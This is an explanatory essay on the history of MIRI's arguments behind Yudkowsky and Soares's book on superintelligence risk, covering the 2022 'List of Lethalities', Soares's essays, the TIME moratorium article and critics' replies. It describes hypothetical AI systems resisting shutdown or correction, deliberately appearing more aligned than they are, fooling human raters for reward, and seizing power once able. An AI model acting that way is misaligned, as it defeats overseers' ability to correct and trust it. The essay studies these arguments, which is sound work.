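# How MIRI's earlier writing led to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

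## The thesis, its authors and MIRI before 2022

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book about artificial intelligence for general readers that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit. They argue that if anyone soon built a machine much smarter than people, it would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop companies from trying. Little of this was new in 2025, as Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for more than twenty years, mostly for a small technical readership. MIRI was originally founded to build such a machine as fast as possible.

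### What the thesis claims

The book's central claim, "the thesis" from here on, is that if any company or group, in any country, builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything close to the "present understanding" of AI, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) quotes this claim in a fundraising appeal. The authors add that they do not mean it as hyperbole. They also write that nobody has built such a machine yet and that people can still prevent it.

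Superintelligence here means AI that substantially surpasses humans in every kind of thinking. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch and could beat any human player after three days, does not qualify because it could only play Go. A superintelligence would be that far ahead of humans in physics, persuasion, military planning and the design of further AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A single AGI system could do both an accountant's job and a chemist's, though not necessarily better than a good professional. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, but the thesis concerns superintelligence.

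The thesis is a conditional, so it leaves open whether anyone will ever build a superintelligence. Someone could accept it and still expect humanity to survive because the technology proves out of reach, governments ban it, or researchers find better methods first. Slow progress in AI would not be evidence against the thesis. It would be weaker if someone showed that present methods can give a superintelligence goals that people can live with, or gave a good reason to think that a hostile one would lose. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the thesis unproven on similar grounds, saying the book does not settle how hard it is to control an AI's goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

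Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict when superintelligence will arrive. They distinguish easy calls about the future from hard ones, and they consider this a hard one. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves to Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also point out that forecasts have shifted. In 2021 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049; a year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. The middle part of the book tells a story in which an AI exterminates humanity, but the supplement's *Resources for Part II* says that this "isn't a prediction" either.

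The authors do make forecasts of their own. In October 2026, Tech Times UK reported in *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* that Soares estimated AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, and that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years. *The Problem* (2024), a long web essay written mainly by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, says MIRI's research leaders put the likelihood of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. That figure includes the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, whereas the thesis is about what happens if somebody does. Critics who attack the thesis by attacking MIRI's dates are confusing it with a forecast.

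The claim that everyone "will die" appears with different degrees of certainty. The book states it without qualification. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares called universal death "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence, and *The Problem* calls it "the expected outcome". In *Book Review*, a sympathetic reviewer agreed with the thesis but wanted a "probably" before "dies".

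The two conditions are also looser than they look. "Anything remotely like" sets no threshold, so it is unclear how much would have to change before the thesis stopped applying. MIRI does think such a change is possible. The version of *The Problem* on the web forum LessWrong says there should in principle be ways to build AI without the present defects, though finding them might take several generations of researchers.

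### The ideas behind it

"Current techniques" means, above all, gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its measured error. A language model such as ChatGPT consists of a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which start out random. The training program gives the network some text, say "The capital of France is", and compares the network's guess with the word that really comes next. If the network gave "Paris" a low probability, the error is large. Calculus then yields a slope for each weight: how much the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The program shifts every weight a small step downhill,

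new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error),

and goes on to the next piece of text. After an enormous number of such steps the network predicts text well. A further round of training on narrower material turns it into an assistant.

Engineers don't choose the value of any particular weight or know what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that AIs are "grown, not crafted", and they compare understanding a network from its weights to predicting a person from their DNA. A biologist can read eye colour from a genome but not whether the person will keep a promise, and in MIRI's view, researchers who study the insides of networks are at a similar stage. "Present understanding" refers to this limited knowledge.

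Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Good behaviour in training does not show that an AI is aligned. *The Problem* gives the example of a tiger whose trainer has taught it not to eat him. The tiger has learned to connect certain acts with the whip but does not share the trainer's wish to go on living, so it will attack him if it gets hungry enough. Similarly, an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without caring about the answers. MIRI's minimum standard for aligning a superintelligence is very low. Yudkowsky would have called it a success if an AI did something useful and left survivors.

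Orthogonality is the claim that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a smart AI will not automatically work out what is right and do it. The book avoids the word and explains the idea with a car journey. A driver who arrives at the supermarket has done well if he wanted groceries and badly if he was trying to reach an emergency room, and his driving skill does not determine which he wanted. Orthogonality implies only that making an AI cleverer will not make its goals good. The separate argument that its goals will in fact be bad rests on how training works.

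Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an AI reason to gain resources and avoid being stopped. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, takes its opponent's pieces because that makes the opponent easier to beat, not out of dislike. Bensinger gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is anyone who wants to switch the AI off or give it a new goal, because the AI would then stop moving the ball. An AI needs only a goal and skill at planning to behave this way, not an instinct for self-preservation.

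One reader of the LessWrong version, who studies the insides of language models, objected that such a model is very easy to shut down in practice, because there is a button, the model typically runs in a sealed-off environment, and it does not know in advance that anyone will press the button. That is a fair description of a chatbot, but a weaker answer to the argument, which is about systems that plan over months and understand their own situation. Another reader asked whether developers could make an AI that pursues its goal while accepting that the goal may change. MIRI calls this property corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Soares had been working on it since at least 2015.

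Together, these ideas outline the case, and each has its own history and critics. The argument is that gradient descent produces goals nobody chose, that intelligence does not correct them, that almost any such goals bring the AI into competition with people for control and materials, and that a superintelligence would win.

### The authors and their institute

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, co-founded MIRI, whose page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as a founding researcher of the field of alignment. Before joining MIRI, Soares worked in software at Microsoft and Google, according to his publisher, Hachette Book Group. MIRI's *Our Team* credits him as the main author of most of the research agenda that MIRI followed in the mid-2010s. He became executive director at the start of June 2015, as he announced in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, and led the organisation until 2023, when Malo Bourgon became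 chief executive and Soares became president. In that role, he helps set strategy and, with Bourgon and MIRI's policy researchers, does much of the talking to officials and politicians.

MIRI is a small organisation that expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. One team, of roughly seven people counting the book's two authors, works on communications. Another studies how governments could halt the development of superintelligence and check that other governments were doing the same. MIRI still does a little technical alignment research, which was most of its work until about 2022.

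### From building it to aligning it, 2000–2021

Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its purpose was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so the sooner the machine existed, the sooner it would start doing good. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make sure the machine behaved well, he decided that this assumption was false. The orthogonality thesis, of which he is the best-known advocate, is thus partly a correction of his own earlier mistake. Around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the problem of "Friendly AI", which is now called alignment.

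From about 2006 to 2012 the institute put most of its effort into building communities concerned with humanity's survival and with clear reasoning, among them the "rationality" community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. It also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute sold the conference after the 2012 meeting and took its present name around the same time. The results of this work were mixed by MIRI's own standards. At one of its conferences it introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of DeepMind, to their first major funder, Peter Thiel. Sam Altman later said Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The book expresses "ambivalence or regret" about these outcomes. Transformer's *Book Review* is blunter and casts Yudkowsky as a figure from Greek tragedy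 whose warnings made the dangerous technology attractive.

In 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach and took up mathematics. It gave the name "agent foundations" to the study of what it would mean for a machine to reason and decide well in cases where the textbook picture of an agent fails. In that picture, an agent is like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, sees the screen and presses the buttons. A real AI, however, is part of the world it reasons about. It can predict its own choices or prove things about them, and where to draw the line between it and its surroundings is partly a choice. MIRI hoped that a theory of such agents would let people state the alignment problem exactly, and so perhaps solve it.

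In 2017 MIRI began a more practical programme that involved far more programming. It kept most of the work secret but made its aims public. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the researchers wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and forms of machine thinking that people could see into. Soares explained there that he cared most about the attempt to find a workable basis for AI that did not use gradient descent. MIRI wanted a different technique whose products people could understand well enough to align.

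It did not find one. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts on it. He was unsure whether the problem was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. They had lost hope partly because the work was slow and they thought AGI might arrive before it produced results. Some staff left, and others stayed to salvage what they could. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most of the other proposals in the field.

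This failure is only weak evidence that no alternative to gradient descent exists, because a few dozen people at most tried for about three years, in secret, and the man in charge could not say why it had not worked. But it helps explain the thesis. The book makes "current techniques" a condition of disaster, which excludes from its claim the kind of alternative that its authors had tried to build. People at MIRI do not regard all the research of those years as wasted. An employee commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called agent foundations a clear success, with ideas that others still use, but judged that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet and had produced essentially nothing.

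MIRI spent 2021 looking for a better plan and debating with other alignment researchers. By the end of the year Yudkowsky was writing that the position looked "incredibly grim" and that hard work alone would not get humanity out of it. The main texts in the history of the thesis come from this point on, with one exception:

- **December 2020:** *2020 updates and strategy*, in which Soares gives up on the 2017 programme.
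- **June 2022:** Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (the 2022 list), his numbered reasons for expecting catastrophe.
- **2022–2023:** Soares's essays on AI risk and alignment.
- **March 2023:** Yudkowsky's article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.
- **January 2024:** MIRI's strategy update, which puts policy and public communication ahead of research.
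- **Winter 2024–25:** *The Problem*, MIRI's case in the form of a web essay.
- **September 2025:** *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with its online supplement and a draft treaty.

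## Where the book's technical arguments come from

The argument for the thesis has four steps. First, engineers grow AIs instead of designing them, so nobody can read an AI's goals. Second, training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as if it wants things. Third, the AI comes to want something different from what its makers trained it for. Fourth, the makers have to get its goals right on the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone, because they cannot correct a failure afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares had published all of this by the end of 2023, mostly in the 2022 list and in three essays by Soares. The book changes the order and many of the examples. It also stops relying on the claim that AI will probably improve in a sudden jump, which critics had often attacked.

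### Grown, not designed

In point 25 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky complained that nobody knew what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of a modern network. Researchers could draw graphs of where a network was focusing its attention, but they couldn't tell from the graphs whether it was planning to kill anyone. In point 17 he connected this to training. Gradient descent needs an error that a program can calculate, which is possible only for what a network does, such as the answers it gives. An honest network and one that only imitates honesty get the same score if their answers match, so training doesn't favour the honest one. Yudkowsky concluded that there was no general method for putting a particular goal into a network, or for checking that it was there. In point 33 he added that a network's concepts are probably so unlike ours that people could not follow its thinking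 even if they could see it.

Chapter 2, "Grown, Not Crafted", covers the same ground more slowly. According to the online supplement's *Resources for Chapter 2*, the chapter explains, among other things, what gradient descent is and how such a simple process can yield flexible abilities. Yudkowsky took both for granted in his 2022 list and did not get to the inscrutable matrices until more than halfway through. The book needs to explain this material early because a reader who thinks of AI as ordinary software will assume that a programmer can find a bad goal and delete it.

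Yudkowsky wrote in point 25 that we have "no idea" what is going on inside neural networks. This is too strong, since researchers can now see inside them in limited ways, but the argument only requires that nobody can reliably read a network's goals. Yudkowsky also thought that reading them would not be enough. He wrote in point 26 that knowing a network is planning murder does not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't.

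### Acting as if it wants things

The 2022 list has no point devoted to this step. Yudkowsky assumed that his readers already knew why a capable AI would pursue resources and resist being stopped, and told those who didn't to find a different introduction. Soares set out the missing argument in November 2023, in the essay *Ability to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks Correlates With Wanting Things in the Behaviorist Sense*. The AIs of the time were poor at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact.

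By Soares's definition, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The definition doesn't involve feelings. For example, an AI might be in charge of building a bridge over three years when a supplier goes bankrupt and then the river floods the site. Nobody can write out the right response to every such setback in advance, so an AI that finishes the bridge must keep noticing when it is off course and finding another way to get the bridge built. Yudkowsky and Soares kept this definition for the book. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they explain that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change.

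Soares's definition doesn't specify what the AI wants, which is consistent with orthogonality. Chapter 3, "Learning to Want", connects wanting to training by arguing that each success strengthens whatever in the network got it past the obstacles, so developers who train for results get persistence whether or not they meant to.

Soares's argument has a gap, however, because an AI could be very persistent at each job it gets and want nothing between jobs, just as Stockfish pursues checkmate through every obstacle and has no plans for after the game. The argument becomes more convincing as the jobs get longer and vaguer, since an AI that runs a company for ten years has few moments at which the job is over. It is much less convincing for a two-hour programming task.

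### Wants that nobody trained for

According to point 16 of the 2022 list, even if developers could measure exactly what they wanted, training hard on that measure would not make the network adopt it as a goal. In practice the measure is also faulty, because human raters make regular, predictable errors (point 20) and an AI can get a high rating by fooling or replacing them (point 18). More generally, training works on sensor data and reward signals, while developers care about the world behind them (point 19). If the signal is a webcam image, for example, no pattern of pixels guarantees that the people outside the frame are safe.

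In point 21, Yudkowsky explains why he expects skills to survive new conditions better than good goals do. An AI that overestimates the strength of a beam finds out when the beam breaks, and further training corrects the mistake. Nothing similar corrects its goals. One AI might want people to be well and another might want people to press a thumbs-up button. They behave alike as long as helping people is the best way to get the button pressed, and gradient descent leaves both as they are. Their behavior differs only when the second AI finds an easier way to get its thumbs-up.

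The best-known illustration is human evolution, which Yudkowsky has used in three rather different ways. In November 2007 he published two short essays on it, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* and *Thou Art Godshatter*. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so because calories were scarce. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but the taste remains, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody who was really trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. He gave sex with birth control as another example. Selection had a single criterion, but it produced creatures with many separate desires, none of which was a desire to spread their genes. He was mainly explaining why human values are complicated, and hence why no single simple principle would do as an AI's goal.

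By 2022 Yudkowsky was using human evolution as evidence about AI training. Natural selection and gradient descent both adjust a mind from outside according to a score, and natural selection is the only such process known to have produced general intelligence. It selected for spreading genes, but the humans it produced did not adopt that as their goal. Point 15 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" adds an argument about timing. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, human behaviour still served the spreading of genes some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capability. Technology, including contraception, then arrived in one fast burst. An observer who had watched only the first 40,000 years would have concluded that humans were well aligned with natural selection.

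The book returns to the example of taste in chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For". People evolved to like sugar because it supplied energy, but they went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost none. Like contraception, sucralose shows that humans did not end up wanting what evolution selected for, but it also shows how hard it would have been to predict what they would want instead. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this difficulty more than the 2022 list does, and write that the link between an AI's training and its eventual wants is "possibly not predictable in principle". They add that some odd wants might appear only after an AI has thought about itself for a long time or built other AIs. They concede that if all the problems showed up early and had easy solutions, their title would have to be about what happens if any *fool* builds it.

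Chapter 5, "Its Favorite Things", argues that an AI with odd wants would be dangerous. Its supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, mainly argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope, he answered with the comparison to evolution.

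Soares had made a more dramatic version of the argument in June 2022, days after the list, in *A Central AI Alignment Problem*. He expected that at some point an AI would become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology without separate training in each, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocketry. At the same time, its good behaviour would turn out to be shallow. He called this the "sharp left turn". Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objected that the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Humans began to pass on their learning through culture, and so improved much faster than their genes did. AI training already keeps what a network learns, so there is no similar bottleneck to remove. That is a good reason not to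 predict a jump from human history, but it doesn't answer the point about sucralose, which people would have invented eventually even if they had improved more slowly.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center and had earlier led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, went further in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to the list. He thought natural selection was "a relatively weak analogy" for training because developers can shape training deliberately, and that animal breeding was a better one. If people bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he expected the result to be friendly humans across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the programme, he thought it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. The later essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy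 for gradient descent* uses the same comparison to argue against the book's chapter 4.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, made a similar complaint when he reviewed the book on X in September 2025. He argued that AI developers are trying to get good behaviour in new surroundings, whereas evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would keep spreading their genes in new surroundings. Developers can also watch an AI in many environments, including ones designed to trip it up, and can partly look inside it. They can train it away from wanting power, a desire that natural selection often favoured. MacAskill accepted the comparison as a way of showing laypeople that training does not automatically produce the intended result, but he did not think it was much evidence of how hard alignment is.

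People at MIRI accepted part of this criticism. Max Harms, in *Max Harms's Shortform*, agreed that the comparison with evolution was informative but of limited value. Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), pointed out that the book discusses the differences between evolution and engineering. He said the comparison supports one claim, that the link between what a process trains for and what a much smarter mind ends up pursuing is complicated by default. He then argued, without relying on evolution, that training for success produces minds with many competing drives, which balance out in a way that happens to succeed in training. He said that today's AIs show signs of this and that developers' fixes tend to mask problems. He gave the example of a model that behaves well until its users switch to Portuguese.

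This is a better argument than the one from evolution, because researchers can check it on real systems. Two Anthropic publications from 2026 bear on it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although advising someone on a dilemma is very different from facing one. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey, however, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judged that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts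 to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The direct training that failed was the kind of shallow patch Bensinger describes. The advice training succeeded, which counts against any claim that good behaviour never carries over to new situations and fits Christiano's view that much depends on how people run the breeding programme. But none of these models could have overpowered its makers. Like MIRI, Christiano expected breeding to fail eventually, so they disagree largely about how far good behaviour would carry over and what people could do with friendly AIs before then.

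### The first critical try

Yudkowsky wrote in point 3 that practically all of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try, because the mistake people would learn the most from would also kill them. He did not think alignment was impossible. With unlimited retries, he expected people to work out which ideas were sound within a hundred years. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thought they could perhaps build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

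Points 10 to 15 explain why practice on weaker AIs may not help enough. Developers cannot train an AI not to kill them by penalizing it after it does, so they have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that the results carry over to stronger AIs (point 10). They cannot avoid this problem by using AI only for jobs it has rehearsed, because nobody can repeatedly rehearse a job big enough to stop other developers from building a dangerous AI (point 11). Greater intelligence also gives an AI new options, and old problems may return after developers first fix them (point 12).

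In point 13, Yudkowsky says that one problem developers should expect from a superintelligence is that it will deliberately look more aligned than it is. Nobody knows when this problem will first appear relative to the others, so he guesses that it comes in the middle, which would mean that about half of the problems first appear after AIs have begun to hide problems. If deception instead appears early and clumsily, developers can study it while they can still catch it, but they then face most of the other problems with a deceptive AI.

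In point 14 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities," Yudkowsky argued that an AI that really could defeat its makers would be considering that option for the first time. Developers can give a weaker AI a fake opportunity and train it not to act on it, but he expected such training to produce narrow fixes that would fail in a superintelligence. In point 15, he added that an AI's abilities may grow quickly and break many safeguards at once.

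In October 2023 Soares returned to the subject in *AI as a Science, and Three Obstacles to Alignment Strategies*. He argued that AI researchers had once tried to understand minds, but had given this up to build enormous networks that worked. He wrote that anyone who wanted to revive the science would face three obstacles: insights that help with alignment are likely to help make AIs more powerful too, real solutions are hard to tell from fake ones, and most theories fail on their first real try.

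These arguments became chapters 10 and 11. Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", replaces most of Yudkowsky's abstract reasoning with the engineering history of space probes that nobody can repair after launch, nuclear reactors, and computer security. It calls the periods on either side of the critical try "Before" and "After". The title of chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", restates a complaint Soares made in 2023. The arguments no longer depend on rapid AI progress. Bensinger notes that AI progress stalls at around human level in the book's disaster story, partly to show that a runaway acceleration is not essential.

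Christiano had objected to this part of the argument in 2022. He agreed that alignment must work on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of moving from there to the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Taken literally, the accusation is unfair, because Yudkowsky says in point 3 that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. It better fits the tone of the points that follow, which are almost entirely about why this information will prove inadequate. Christiano expected ordinary trial-and-error research to teach a great deal, and expected AIs to be speeding up that research before any of them could defeat humanity outright.

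MacAskill thought the book skipped the most important period, when AIs go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He pictured humans aligning or controlling an AI slightly weaker than themselves, then working with that AI to align the next, more capable one, and so on. At each step the helpers are stronger than before, and the gap between them and the next AI is small.

Bensinger answered with the analogy of a general who gets one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but at some point the general becomes able to stage a coup, and tests run while a coup would certainly fail are a poor guide to how he will behave once it would succeed. Bensinger thought slower progress would help about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, and he also doubted that progress would stay smooth. Christiano put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30% in 2018, and said in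 2022 that he might raise it to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he later did.

Bensinger expected humans and AIs of less than superhuman ability to make "basically none" of the necessary progress if companies raced ahead. He argued that an AI not smart enough to notice its own odd preferences is probably not smart enough to do the research either. This is the main disagreement between the two sides, and the least developed part of MIRI's case. Even in the friendly discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a participant said he had often seen the Before and After argument made in passing but never in depth, and the reply was a link to a page of the online supplement.

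The example of the general is a good reason to distrust a clean test record but a weaker reason to be nearly certain of disaster. As MacAskill pointed out in his response to Bensinger, developers will see many AIs at many levels of ability, and some of those AIs may try something and fail. If MIRI thinks present work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, it has to explain why it is so sure the work will stay insufficient, even with extra time and help from AIs. MacAskill put the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was less optimistic than MacAskill, but he told Bensinger that the book emphasised a much stronger claim than its policy proposals needed and failed to justify it.

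## From a world-saving AI to a ban on building one

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that this kind of restraint would only postpone the disaster, and that somebody had to build an aligned AI and use it to stop everyone else. By early 2024 MIRI had given up on that plan and was asking for a worldwide halt, though its view of what an unaligned superintelligence would do had barely changed.

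### The pivotal act

In point 4 of the 2022 list, which MIRI has since republished in a revised edition, Yudkowsky explained why people could not simply decide against building AGI. The chips that train AI (GPUs) are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build a dangerous system. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the big developers held back together, someone else would still gain that ability later. The only exception he allowed was a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software everywhere on Earth. He did not treat this as a realistic option, and pointed out that the leaders of some large AI groups openly scorned talk of safety.

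Building only weak, harmless AIs would not help either (point 5). Yudkowsky compared such an AI to a sponge, which is also very safe but does not prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. So whoever built AGI first had to use it for a pivotal act, a large action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI (point 6).

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was "burn all GPUs", in which an AI would build molecule-sized machines to find and destroy the chips that anyone could use to train a rival. He said he did not advocate this, because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. But he thought every pivotal act he knew of was too far outside respectable opinion to discuss openly, so he picked one he could honestly disown. He wanted to convey how powerful the AI would have to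 be, and considered the example a "mild overestimate". He also tested other people's alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. In his view, many of them worked only on systems too weak to do so.

In point 7, Yudkowsky denied that a weaker AI could stop every other developer. He argued that this takes a great deal of power, and that if some modest measure were enough, people could take it now without waiting for AI. He thought it would be "cool" to have GPT-4 make well-sourced scientific arguments on Twitter, but that this would not stop Facebook.

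In his 2022 reply, Christiano argued that it was a mistake to look for one decisive act. He expected aligned AIs to lower the risk in many smaller ways, for example by speeding up alignment research or demonstrating the danger so clearly that people acted on it. The first developer would then not need an AI that could burn the world's GPUs, whereas Yudkowsky thought the only remedy was an AI strong enough to kill everyone, which its makers would have to align on the first critical try.

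Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to manage that. On 1 April 2022, two months before the list, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and Yudkowsky opened by saying it was obvious that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling very poor odds added as much dignity as doubling good ones. By this measure, some work was still worth doing, even if it would almost certainly fail. MIRI's hopes were at their lowest, and Yudkowsky did not ask governments to do anything in either the post or the list.

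### The article in TIME

Yudkowsky turned to governments in an article for TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing, but he did not sign because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also knew of no safety plan that would succeed with six more months. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out alignment, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

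Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down all large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap as better algorithms got more out of the same chips. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. He might have exempted AIs trained only on problems in biology, provided they never started talking or planning, but he would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

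The most controversial passage was about countries that refused to join. If one of them was building a large cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

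Some critics read this as a call for violence, and others said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that would not sign. Yudkowsky answered in two addenda. On 30 March he wrote that all law rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail, and that making a treaty work may require sanctions or war. He said he had been open about this so that opponents could argue that the treaty did not justify such force. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he thinks many restrictions on house building are wrong, but he does not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them.

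In the second addendum, dated 31 March, Yudkowsky clarified that countries should destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, but that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allied countries to announce this policy well in advance, because he thought unclear commitments had helped start both world wars. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that striking a country outside one would be extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished reactor in Iraq as a precedent.

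The TIME article asks countries to accept some risk of nuclear war, though it does not propose nuclear strikes. Whether accepting that risk is reasonable depends on how likely those countries think superintelligence is to kill everyone. Shlegeris complains that MIRI's policies require only a much weaker claim than the thesis, which is a fair complaint about tracking chips but harder to apply to bombing a nuclear power.

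The second addendum also contains an early version of the thesis. "If anyone anywhere builds a sufficiently powerful AI," Yudkowsky wrote, "under anything remotely like present conditions, everyone will die." The book's title shortens this sentence. The book itself replaces "sufficiently powerful AI" with "artificial superintelligence" and splits "present conditions" into current techniques and present understanding. Yudkowsky had been slightly more careful in the original article, where he called universal death "the most likely result".

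Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the policy. He called it a last resort, and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to find other options because he doubted this one would be available. "I expect that we all die," he added. But he felt "a tiny flash of hope" when some of his friends told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI.

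### The strategy update of January 2024

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced its change of course and set out three objectives it had adopted during 2023. The first was policy, which meant making the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. The second was communications, mainly to support the policy work. The third was research, which had been MIRI's main work since 2013, and some of it would now support the other two objectives.

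Bourgon gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some MIRI staff had expected, and in a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The second was that the public had responded better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

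Neither reason resolves point 4, since chips and algorithms were still spreading in 2024, as they had been in 2022. MIRI had changed its view of politics, but only slightly. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

As a fallback, he suggested that governments unwilling to impose a moratorium could build an off switch, the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. An off switch is easier to agree to than a halt because it commits nobody to using it. Governments would still have to learn where the chips are and gain the power to turn them off, but a halt would require both anyway.

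MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, but he admitted that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume. To get around this problem, Soares proposed making people smarter, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers, and leaving alignment to them. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. In 2022 he had needed an aligned AI to get humanity through the dangerous period, but now he was counting on governments to maintain the halt until smarter people could take over the work on alignment.

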